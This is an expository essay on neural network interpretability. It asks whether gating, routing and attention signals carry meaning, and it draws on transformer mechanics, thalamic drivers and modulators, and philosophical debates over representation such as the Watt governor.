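# Control signals and content representations in neural network interpretation

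## How networks gate, route and allocate, and how researchers read their states

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal computations. Much of the work involves assigning meanings to internal states. For example, a researcher who finds a pattern of activity that appears whenever a text mentions Paris may conclude that the pattern represents Paris. Some states are hard to interpret this way because they do little except open or close a path for another state, or determine which part of the network runs next. Such a state can be called a control signal, and the state it lets through, blocks, scales or routes is its payload. The question is whether a control signal has any meaning beyond its effects.

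### Hidden states and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. The vectors between the network's input and output are its hidden states, or activations. The weights, which determine how each layer transforms its input, stay fixed after training, but the hidden states change with each input. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and updates its hidden state at every step, so the state acts as a running memory.

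Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, which starts out as a plain encoding of that token. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers exchange information through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

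$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding, and the other two terms are what the two halves of layer $k$ add. The attention half moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) half transforms the vector at each token separately. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can separate out what each component contributed. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so components can write information in different directions, where only some later components read it. Space is still limited, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear out old information by adding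 the negative of what they find. Such components are hard to reconcile with the expectation that every state is about something.

### Gates, routers and attention

The simplest way for one state to control another is to multiply it. A gate is a control signal that does this, usually with numbers between 0 and 1. The best-known gates are in two kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). A GRU's update gate mixes the old memory with a newly computed candidate. In the convention that *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (2026) follows, a gate value of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of the old number and adds one tenth of the new one. These proportions are the same whether the memory holds the subject of a sentence or a count of open brackets. Many transformers also have multiplicative gates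 inside their MLP layers.

A router is a component that selects which other components process an input. Routers belong to mixture-of-experts models, in which several parallel networks, the experts, take the place of a single MLP. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the computation. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $g_i(x)$ that sum to one. Only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities run. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of selected experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer produces

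$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Typical mixture-of-experts models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer, and a model can run with only 2–15% of its parameters active on any one input. The design is now common. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) checked a public ranking of language models and found that the top ten with disclosed architectures all used it.

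Routing also allocates computation. Without a correction, training tends to produce a router that sends most inputs to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. Some routing decisions may therefore reflect the need to balance the load across experts rather than anything in the text.

The controller in *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) is a clearer example of a control signal than any router trained at scale. It takes in a few numbers, such as the current step and the size of the problem, and outputs a vector with one entry per module, set to 1 for the module that runs and 0 for all the others. It also outputs the addresses of the memory cells that hold the content, where the module reads its inputs and writes its results.

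For each token, an attention head scores the tokens it can draw on (in a language model, the current one and those before it), and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, so more weight on one token means less on the others. The head then averages the tokens' value vectors using those weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of which tokens to take information from is completely separable from what information the head takes and how it writes it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes the same division using two matrices per head, one that scores pairs of positions and one that turns what the head reads into what it writes. In this view, the attention weights are control signals and the value vectors are the content they route.

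Attention weights depend on more information than recurrent gates do. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) points out that an LSTM's gates do not depend on how the content at the current position relates to the content at other positions, whereas an attention weight is computed by comparing them. Even so, each weight is a single number and does not contain the content it moves.

Gating, routing and allocation overlap. A router's probabilities both select experts and scale their outputs, and an attention weight near zero works much like a closed gate. Components that nobody designed as gates can also act as them. According to *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), certain neurons in ordinary MLP layers act as on/off switches for a continuous signal.

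### What each method of reading a state can answer

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates explanations of what makes a component activate from explanations of what happens once it has. Probes and sparse autoencoders mostly address the first, while direct logit attribution, ablation and interchange interventions address the second.

A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, that predicts a property of the input from a hidden state. The researcher labels a set of inputs, for example by whether the verb is singular or plural, records the hidden state for each, and fits the probe to predict the labels from the states. The method is therefore limited to properties that the researcher has chosen to label. Accurate predictions on new inputs show only that the state carries information about the property. Sharkey and colleagues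 warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between the information one can decode from a state and the information the network uses, and cite earlier findings that models encode linguistic properties their task does not require.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained, without labels, to reconstruct the hidden states of the network under study through a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each unit of the wide layer (a "latent") will stand for one. Researchers use the method to find which recurring patterns make up a state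 and which inputs each pattern appears on. The reconstructions lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4, with its activations replaced by the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent autoencoder, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Control signals are also hard to identify this way, because researchers usually name a latent after the inputs that activate it most. A latent that mainly shuts something off downstream will therefore be named after whatever tends to come before the shutoff.

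Newer tools return words directly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation into a description and another to turn the description back into the activation. The descriptions have been useful in audits, but the training rewards reconstruction, and a text can be enough to rebuild an activation without stating what the activation is about.

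A transformer's last step is to multiply the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Since the stream is a sum of what each component adds, a researcher can multiply one component's addition by the same matrix to see which tokens it favours. This method, called direct logit attribution, measures only a component's direct contribution to the output, and Sharkey and colleagues note that it misses every effect that passes through later layers. This is a large limitation for studying control signals. A router in an expert layer scales what the experts add to the stream but adds no vector of its own, so there is nothing to multiply by the matrix. A direction in the stream that a later router responds to can also have zero direct effect on every token's logit and still change which experts run.

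Ablation deletes a component's output, often by setting it to zero, to find out whether a behaviour depends on it. Later components can partly compensate for the loss, so a component whose ablation has little effect may still have been active. Even a large effect does not show what the component was doing. Hu and colleagues give the example of the zebra finch, in which suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The difference arises because sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream. Setting a gate to zero does not remove it, because zero is one of its ordinary settings. In the GRU convention above, that setting replaces the whole memory with the new candidate.

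An interchange intervention avoids this by replacing a state's value, whereas ablation deletes it. The researcher records the state's value on one input, inserts it while the network processes another, and observes the output. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the value is recorded on "the capital of Italy is" and inserted while the network processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the state carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The test doesn't show whether the state carries what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. It suits gates well because a researcher can replace the gate's value alone, leave the payload unchanged, and see whether the payload now gets through. Such swaps also provide the criterion for causal abstraction, a relation between a network and a simple causal model that predicts their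 effects.

### A gate that closes at full stops

A recurrent network might have a gate that drops to zero at every full stop, which erases the network's memory of the sentence just finished. A probe on the gate would detect the end of a sentence almost perfectly. One interpretation is that the gate represents the fact that the sentence has ended, which would make it a state that can be false. Another is that it represents an instruction to erase, which the rest of the network could follow or fail to follow. A third is that it represents nothing and erases the memory the way a light switch turns off a lamp. The probe's accuracy can't decide between these interpretations because it is the same on all of them. Ablating the gate or swapping its value can't decide between them either, because it would only show that the gate erases the memory, which is true on all three.

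Knowing how a network was designed does not settle whether a signal represents content or only exerts control. *Modular Neural Computer* describes its controller as identifying the current phase of the algorithm, which suggests that the controller's output vector represents that phase. But the machine works as long as the 1 in that vector is in the right position.

The disagreement matters in practice when a module's states match no human concept. Experts are the obvious case, since Lasy and colleagues recount that earlier attempts to find one clear subject for each expert mostly failed. The states may carry a concept for which people have no word, in which case the researcher should keep searching with a richer vocabulary. Barez and colleagues allow for such "machine-specific" concepts and consider them underexplored. Alternatively, the researcher may have divided the network into the wrong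 units and need a better decomposition. Or there may be no concept to find, because the states only open and close paths. Further labelling is then wasted effort, and the researcher should measure how the states affect other states. However, a researcher who assumes this too early will miss concepts that the states do carry.

Reading these states correctly now matters more. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards near-term safety work, partly because capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors have to inspect activations directly. Those activations are not already separated into control signals and content. Ye and colleagues describe the residual stream as both state and instruction, because the same vector holds the material and determines the next operation on it. In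 a mixture-of-experts layer, the router's matrix at least shows which part of the vector can affect the choice of expert. An ordinary transformer has no router, so the interpreter must first work out which states, if any, are control signals.

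## What makes an internal state a control signal

To find the control signals in a network, a researcher needs a definition that works on states nobody has labelled. If control signals are defined as states that mainly select, scale or time an operation on other states, the definition must also specify what in a network counts as an operation and what counts as the thing operated on, since this isn't obvious. Computer engineers and neuroscientists make a similar distinction, on different grounds.

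### Control lines and modulators

A processor's datapath consists of registers that hold numbers, an arithmetic unit that combines them and buses that carry them. Its control unit converts each coded instruction into signals that direct those parts. In the MIC-1, a simple processor that Andrew Tanenbaum invented for teaching, one group of control lines determines which register puts its number on the bus to the arithmetic unit, and another determines which registers store the result. Only one register can use the first bus at a time, because two numbers sent together would corrupt each other, but several can store the same result. Control and data are easy to tell apart here because the designer gave them separate wires. The separation isn't complete even in a computer, because instructions are stored in memory as numbers, and a program that copies another program handles the copied instructions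 as data.

Nobody designed the brain's wiring, so neuroscientists have to classify its signals by their effects. In *On the actions that one nerve cell can have on another*, Sherman and Guillery (1998) divided the inputs to a nerve cell into drivers and modulators. A driver passes on its receptive field properties, meaning the kinds of stimulus it responds to. A modulator changes the probability of certain aspects of that transmission.

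The model case is the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. *Thalamocortical Circuitry Matters* (Sherman, 2023) explains that the relay cells respond to almost the same stimuli as the retinal cells that feed them, namely a spot and its surround in one eye. They also receive input from layer 6 of the visual cortex, where cells respond to both eyes and prefer edges at a particular angle. The relay cells show neither property, so the cortical input must have a function other than passing these properties on. One likely function is to switch the relay cell's firing mode. A pulse of current produces a stream of spikes that lasts as long as the pulse if the cell starts at −59 millivolts, but only one short burst if it starts at −70 millivolts. Layer 6 input can push the cell towards the first mode.

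The layer 6 cells carry plenty of information, but they count as modulators because the relay cells do not pass it on. The label therefore describes an input's effect on a particular target. An input's position in the circuit is a poor guide to whether it drives or modulates, because modulation running forward through the cortex and drive running backward are both common, as *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* notes. Some inputs fit neither label. Bickford (2016), in *Thalamic Circuit Diversity*, describes regions of the thalamus where no single input is the driver. Many medium-sized inputs from the midbrain converge on one cell there, and the cell may then have a receptive field that none of the inputs has.

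### Three candidate definitions

Under an architectural definition, a state is a control signal if the network multiplies another state by it or uses it to choose between states. *The Quarks of Attention* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2022) comes close to this definition. It classifies attention mechanisms by source, target and operation, and reserves "gating" for multiplication. A researcher can apply the architectural definition by reading the network's code, but it leaves out control by addition, which Baldi and Vershynin also describe. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Given an input of 8 it outputs 8, but if another unit adds −100 to that input, it outputs 0.

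Trained networks use this kind of control. In *A Mathematical Theory of Context Controlled Semantic Development*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) trained a ReLU network with no component labelled as a gate to list the properties of objects, some of which applied only in certain contexts. They then built a linear network with explicit gates on its hidden units. One group of units was on in all three contexts, and three other groups were each on in two. During training, the error of both networks fell along exactly the same curve. According to Jarvis and colleagues, only one gated linear network can produce that curve, so its gating pattern must be the one the ReLU network had learned.

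A functional definition covers such cases by counting a state as a control signal if it changes which operation the network applies, rather than what the network applies it to. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) similarly describes gating as controlling the flow of information without necessarily distorting its content. Most researchers probably have the functional definition in mind, but it assumes that the computation is already divided into operations and the things they act on.

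The third candidate is low bandwidth, meaning that a control signal has few values and affects many. Low bandwidth is only a reason to suspect control. An attention weight fits well, since one number scales a whole value vector. The output gates in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), which multiply what an attention head produces, don't always fit. In one version, a single number scales the head's entire output. In another, each entry has its own number, so the gate has as many values as its payload, yet it does the same job. In the brain, the modulatory systems that have been known for longer, such as the one that uses acetylcholine, act diffusely, but the layer 6 input is precisely targeted. By Sherman's figures, it supplies 30–50% of the synapses on relay cells, while the drivers supply 2–5%.

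### A selector worked by hand

Take a component that chooses between two numbers $a$ and $b$ according to a third, $s$:

$$y = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

Let $a = 3$ and $b = 7$. If $s = 1$ the output is 3, if $s = 0$ it is 7, and if $s = 0.25$ it is 0.75 + 5.25 = 6. All three definitions seem to agree that $s$ is the control signal and that $a$ and $b$ are payloads, at least if each payload is a long vector. Now collect the terms in $s$:

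$$y = b + s\,(a-b) = 7 - 4s$$

This is the same function, and $s = 0.25$ still gives 6, but $s$ now looks like an ordinary quantity that the component multiplies by −4 and adds to 7. While $a$ and $b$ stay at 3 and 7, anyone who knows $y$ can recover $s$ exactly, as $(7-y)/4$. By Sherman and Guillery's test, $s$ would be the driver.

The derivatives show why both readings are possible. The derivative of the output with respect to $a$ is $s$, so $s$ sets how much a change in $a$ affects the output. The derivative with respect to $s$ is $a - b$, so a change in $s$ has a larger effect when the payloads differ more, and no effect when they are equal.

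Whether $s$ looks like a control signal depends on the choice of variables. The formula $y = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$ gives 5 when $s = 0.5$, $a = 3$ and $b = 7$. Exchanging the values of $s$ and $a$ changes the output to $3 \times 0.5 + (1-3) \times 7 = -12.5$, so $s$ has a distinctive role in this formula. The same function can be written as $y = b + s\,d$, where $d = a - b = -4$. Exchanging the values of $s$ and $d$ leaves the output at 5, since they are only multiplied together, so $s$ and $d$ have the same role. A network that holds $a$ and $b$ in its hidden state also holds $a - b$, as a direction in that state, and interchange interventions on $s$ give the same outputs under either formula.

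### The symmetry of products

The problem is clearest in a plain product $g \cdot x$. If $g = 0.5$ and $x = 8$, the result is 4, and the mathematics does not determine whether $g$ halved $x$ or $x$ multiplied $g$ by eight.

Sigaud, Masson and colleagues (2015) focus on this symmetry in *Gated networks*, a survey of networks that multiply the outputs of neurons together. They distinguish a gate that works as a switch from one that multiplies two inputs, and note that the second is more general because a zero in one factor blocks the other. Their standard architecture has three layers. It transforms two of them, multiplies the results entry by entry and transforms the product to predict the third. The layers can exchange roles without changing the computations, so any of them can be the predicted one. Early networks of this type learned how one image had changed into another, a task in which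 neither image gates the other.

Even in recurrent networks, where the word "gate" is most natural, gates can multiply contents together. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi et al., 2023) shows that networks with linear recurrent layers and multiplicative gates can exactly reproduce linear self-attention (attention without the softmax), and that training finds this solution on simple tasks. The gates compute the products of queries, keys and values that attention needs.

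The difficulty with multiplication arises for any function of two inputs, $F(u, v)$, because fixing either input turns the function into an operation on the other. Both inputs therefore qualify as control signals under the functional definition unless a further criterion distinguishes them.

A value between 0 and 1 does not reliably distinguish a control signal from content. Gates usually lie in that range, but so do probabilities, and a network may well have to pass on a probability as content. Baldi and Vershynin suggest using the wiring to tell which signal is the gate. They observe that although multiplication is commutative, only the gated neuron's outgoing connection carries the product. This asymmetry exists in a physical circuit, but in software the product is often a new number that belongs to neither factor.

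Comparing how the two factors vary across inputs is a better way to tell which one is the gate. If $g$ is always 0 or 1 and $x$ ranges widely, the product equals $x$ whenever $g$ is 1, and $g$ is clearly the gate. If $x$ stays near 8 while $g$ moves between 0 and 1, the product is roughly $8g$, and $x$ only sets the scale. The drawback is that the answer depends on which inputs the researcher considers.

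Models of decision-making raise a similar problem. Context may determine which evidence a network uses by changing either the evidence itself or the "selection vector" that picks it up. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* redefines the two by tracing how a unit pulse of input reaches the decision variable. The total effect is the strength of the direct path plus the product of the two connection strengths along the path through intermediate variables. This gives a definite answer only once the modeller has decided which variables are inputs, intermediates and decisions.

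### Feed-forward layers

The gated MLP layers of current transformers show how little the label "gate" guarantees. The usual type is SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists as standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Each neuron compares the residual stream with two learned vectors, which gives two numbers, $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$. Its activation is

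$$\text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The neuron then adds its output vector, multiplied by this activation, to the stream.

Swish has no upper bound. An input of 4 gives about 3.93 and an input of 8 gives about 8.00, so for large positive $x_{\text{gate}}$ the activation is close to the plain product $x_{\text{gate}} \cdot x_{\text{in}}$, where neither factor has a special role. One could also call $\sigma(x_{\text{gate}})$ the gate and $x_{\text{gate}} \cdot x_{\text{in}}$ the payload, in which case $x_{\text{gate}}$ helps to gate itself.

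Trained networks rely on those large values when they are available, but networks can learn to do without them. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) altered the values in small trained language models. In the larger model, with 30 million parameters, the loss rose from a baseline of 3.55 by 0.12 when they capped the values, 0.30 when they tapered them off, and 0.96 when they removed them. If the gate only had to be open or shut, capping should not have raised the loss. But models trained from the start with a gate that falls back to zero at large inputs came within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's loss.

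*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) sorts neurons in 12 models by comparing each neuron's two reading vectors with the vector it writes. In a "conditional enrichment" neuron, the written vector resembles the reading vector that produces $x_{\text{in}}$. In their example, $x_{\text{in}}$ detects a prediction that the next word is "review" and $x_{\text{gate}}$ detects that a verb is likely. The neuron strengthens "review" if a verb is likely, so $x_{\text{gate}}$ acts as the control. In a "proportional change" neuron, the written vector instead resembles the reading vector that produces $x_{\text{gate}}$. The architecture is the same, but the roles are reversed. Now $x_{\text{gate}}$ detects the prediction of "review", and $x_{\text{in}}$ detects the expectation of a verb, which determines how much of "review" the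 neuron adds or subtracts. Gerstner and Schütze also find many neurons whose two reading vectors are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept. They call this double checking, and it is hard to see either factor as controlling the other.

### Attention

Attention illustrates the distinction better. A head scores a pair of positions by multiplying a query vector from one with a key vector from the other, and this product is symmetric. The softmax breaks the symmetry because it normalizes scores only across the keys for each query. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024), a small transformer had to compare a symbol with one stored earlier under a register number. The original item held 74.1% of the attention until the register number in the query was edited, which moved attention to the item stored under the new number. The model then made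 the correct comparison every time. The query determined which stored item the model used without changing the items themselves.

However, values can also help control a head. The size of a position's contribution to the head's output is its attention weight times the length of its value vector (*Abstention and Noise Filtering*, 2026). A weight of 0.9 on a value of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, and a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 5 contributes 0.5. Since the weights must sum to one, a head cannot switch itself off by setting them all to zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes how it can instead switch off by attending to a token whose value vector is very short. The architecture makes that value payload, but its shortness helps turn the head off.

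Training also ties the two sides together. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* derives the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to the score $s_{ij}$ between positions $i$ and $j$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\left(b_{ij} - \mathbb{E}_{\alpha_i}[b]\right)$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $b_{ij}$ measures how far the value at $j$ points in the direction that increases the loss at $i$, and the last term is the weighted average of $b$ over all positions. Training raises the scores of values that are more helpful than average and adjusts those values to suit the queries that use them. A researcher can separate attention weights from values in a single run of the network, but training has shaped each to suit the other.

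### A state that selects its own operation

In a mixture-of-experts layer, Ye and colleagues can separate the part of the vector that affects the router from the rest, but the chosen expert processes both parts.

Suppose a layer has one expert that doubles a number, another that adds ten, and a router that sends numbers above 5 to the doubler and all others to the adder. An input of 6 gives 12 and an input of 4 gives 14. We can write the layer as $F(u, v)$, where $u$ goes to the router and $v$ to the expert. In normal running $u$ and $v$ are the same number, but an experimenter can set them separately, which gives $F(6, 4) = 8$ and $F(4, 6) = 16$. Control and payload are therefore distinct inputs to the layer, even though a single state normally supplies both. A ReLU unit is similar, since the sign of its input determines whether that input gets through.

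### Control as a role

These cases count against treating "control signal" as the name of a kind of state. It names a role that a state has relative to a set of inputs and a decomposition, meaning a choice of variables and of the steps that connect them. Combining Sherman and Guillery's test with the functional definition gives a usable definition, though no single source states it in quite this form. If one step of the computation is $y = F(c, p)$, then $c$ is the control signal and $p$ the payload when differences between values of $p$ carry over into $y$ if $c$ lets them through, and changes in $c$ mostly affect whether, when, where or how strongly those differences carry over.

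This makes $s$ the selector's control signal on inputs where $a$ and $b$ vary. If $a$ and $b are always 3 and 7, the payload has no differences to carry over, and the output just encodes $s$. For a product whose factors vary in the same way and to the same extent, the definition doesn't determine which factor is the control signal, and there is probably no fact about which one is.

Whether a state acts as a control signal is still a matter of fact, because experiments can show whether it plays that role once a researcher has fixed the decomposition and the inputs. Some decompositions are better supported than others. A router is a separate step in the network's code, but a researcher who interprets part of a ReLU layer as a gate needs the kind of evidence that Jarvis and colleagues supplied.

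But then the thesis that control signals have no semantic content can't be about a separate class of states. In the routing example, the router uses the 6 to select the doubler, which then doubles that same 6. If the 6 stands for something when the doubler processes it, it presumably stands for the same thing when the router uses it, unless content also belongs to a state only in a particular role.

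## Information, use and error as conditions on content

Whether the 6 represents anything when the router uses it depends on what representation requires. Someone who says a closed gate means that a sentence has ended might be claiming that the gate correlates with sentence endings, that other components rely on this correlation, or that the gate can misrepresent whether a sentence has ended. Almost every control signal correlates with something in the input, but it is much harder to establish whether any of them can misrepresent it.

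Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish intrinsic meaning, which a state has independently of anyone's interpretation, from meaning that an interpreter gives it. A researcher who names a state "the end-of-sentence gate" gives it the second kind of meaning, but the name does not establish that the state has intrinsic meaning.

### Information

A common measure of correlation is mutual information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it as

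$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$, the entropy of $X$, is the average surprise at learning the value of $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows $Y$.

The gate that closes at full stops might also close at the dot in "Dr." If five tokens in a 100-token text end a sentence and one is the dot in "Dr.", the gate closes six times. An observer who hasn't seen the gate has 0.286 bits of uncertainty about whether a given token ends a sentence. If the gate is open, the token doesn't end a sentence; if it is closed, the probability that it does is 5/6. Seeing the gate reduces the observer's uncertainty to 0.039 bits on average, so the gate carries 0.247 bits of information about sentence endings, or about 86% of the initial uncertainty.

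Any gate that varies with the input carries some information about it. In a deterministic network, the whole input fixes the gate's value, so the mutual information between the two equals the gate's entropy, which is above zero whenever the gate takes more than one value. The claim that control signals have no content therefore can't mean that they carry no information. But carrying information isn't enough to have content. Mutual information is symmetric, so sentence endings carry exactly as much information about the gate as the gate carries about them, and nobody thinks that a sentence ending represents a gate.

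The philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter notion of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, in Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that something is so only if the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. By this standard, our closed gate carries only the information that either a sentence has ended or "Dr." has just occurred, which is true every time the gate closes. If the gate started closing at "Mr." as well, that would just add a third possibility. Information of this kind is never false, so a state that can be wrong must have something more than this information.

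### Ramsey's challenge

One candidate for the missing condition is use. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, gives the example of cells in the frog's retina that fire faster when small, blob-like shapes move past. Researchers call them bug detectors rather than small-moving-blob detectors because the frog responds to their firing in a way suited to catching bugs.

Ramsey (2007) objects in *Representation Reconsidered* that plenty of useful states are not representations. Ramsey's "job description challenge" is to explain how a physical state serves as a representation in the system that contains it. A theory of which content a state has doesn't meet this challenge, because it assumes that the state is a representation. Ramsey's main target is the receptor, a state that theorists call a representation because it responds reliably to some stimulus and influences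 other states. In Ramsey's view, such a state works as a relay circuit or causal mediator, and theorists could stop talking about its content without losing any explanation. In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert recounts Ramsey's example of a person who plants a tree for shade. The person exploits a lawful connection between the tree and the shade, but the tree doesn't inform anyone of anything.

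Ramsey does accept that the elements of a map or model represent things, and illustrates the contrast with two imaginary cars on an S-shaped track. One has rods, and pushing a rod inwards turns the steering wheel the other way. The other has a rudder that runs along a groove that maps the track, and the front wheels copy the rudder's direction. A gate seems more like the rods than the groove. On this view, saying that the gate detects sentence endings adds nothing to saying that full stops close it and that its closing erases the memory.

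One reply is that receptors and maps aren't really distinct. The heights of a mercury column have the same order as the temperatures that cause them, so a thermometer is a one-dimensional map. A gate that closed gradually towards the end of a sentence would be one too, and an on/off gate is the limiting case, with only two positions. Ramsey would then have to accept both receptors and maps as representations or reject both. I find this fairly convincing as a criticism of Ramsey, but it gives little support to the claim that gates represent something, since the internal clocks of plants would also qualify as maps.

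Rupert argues that Ramsey's objection proves too much. Electrostatic forces act everywhere, including in DNA transcription, so if a relation found throughout nature could never support a distinctive explanatory role, molecular biologists would have to give up their concepts. Rupert recognises that Ramsey's deeper worry is about the role itself, and responds by adding requirements for a mental representation. The state must belong to an architecture that explains intelligent behaviour, help guide behaviour towards the thing it tracks, and owe its role to a distinctively cognitive process, such as backpropagation (the standard way of training neural networks). A trained gate owes its role to backpropagation, but so does nearly every other state in the network. Distinguishing representations from those other states therefore depends mostly on the requirement about guiding behaviour, and it's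 unclear whether erasing a memory counts as behaviour towards sentence endings.

### The Watt governor

Philosophers have had much the same argument about a steam engine. In the example from *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger 2025), attaching another loom to an engine would slow it and disturb the looms already running. James Watt's governor corrects for this automatically. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms that have heavy balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. The angle of the arms is a control signal, and the steam is its payload.

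In 1995 Timothy van Gelder offered the governor as a model of how a mind could work without representations. Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately, but denied that the arm angle stands in for engine speed. Van Gelder also pointed out that explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that they don't need the word, because anyone who explains what the arms do is already describing a stand-in. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve linkage could use.

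Van Gelder also argued that correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but adds that the valve uses the correlation between arm angle and engine speed. Van Gelder questioned the correlation itself, because the arms lag behind the engine except when the speed is steady. Bechtel replies that a representation can be late or partly wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which an alarm built to detect radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if it only ever gave false alarms. Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something it is also changing.

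Anthony Chemero raised a harder problem. Even if the arm angle does represent speed, the equations already explain how the governor works, so what does its content add? This is close to the thesis about control signals, with a steam valve in place of a memory. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, answers with an analysis by Nielsen, who starts from the equation for the arms:

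$$\frac{d^2\varphi}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi - \frac{g}{l}\sin\varphi - r\,\frac{d\varphi}{dt}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the arm angle, $\omega$ the engine speed, $n$ the gearing, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ the friction at the hinges. Nielsen solves it for the speed:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\frac{d^2\varphi}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{l}\sin\varphi + r\,\frac{d\varphi}{dt}}{\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi}}$$

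The angle, its rate of change and its acceleration together give the exact speed, whereas the same angle alone can occur at different speeds. Suppose the arms are half a metre long and stand at 60°, with $n = 1$, $r = 2$ and no acceleration. The speed is 6.26 radians per second if the arms are still, 6.44 if they are rising at 0.5 radians per second, and 6.07 if they are falling at that rate. Nielsen and Bechtel conclude that the dynamical equations describe what the arms represent, so dynamical and representational accounts are compatible.

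The analysis shows that the arms carry exact information about speed, but it's less clear that the valve uses all of it. The valve's opening depends on the angle alone, so it is the same at 6.44 as at 6.07. Bechtel notes that the valve is closing in one case and opening in the other, but that follows from the angle changing. The analysis also allows few cases of error. Once the rate of change and the acceleration count as part of the representation, the lag is no longer an error, and a governor in good order never misrepresents speed. Only a fault such as a rusty hinge, which changes $r$, could make it do so.

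Weinberger points out that van Gelder and Nielsen both concentrate on the arms and neglect the equation for the engine. The engine's speed is steady only when the turning force from the steam equals the opposing force from the workload. A heavier workload therefore needs more steam, and the arms let in more steam only when they hang lower, which requires the engine to run a little slower. So, contrary to most descriptions, the governor does not hold the speed constant, and its more important function is to match steam to workload. Weinberger's subject is causal control, but the point complicates Bechtel's case. At steady speeds the arm angle correlates with workload as well as with speed, and if its content depends on its function, workload is at least as good a candidate for that content as speed.

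Others have objected that calling the angle a representation helps people understand the governor, but that the governor itself contains no representations. Bechtel answers that a controller must carry information about the conditions it responds to and connect to something that uses this information. Control systems are therefore the natural place to look for representations. If Bechtel is right, the thesis that control signals lack content is nearly the opposite of the truth. Ramsey could reply that a relay also carries information to something that uses it.

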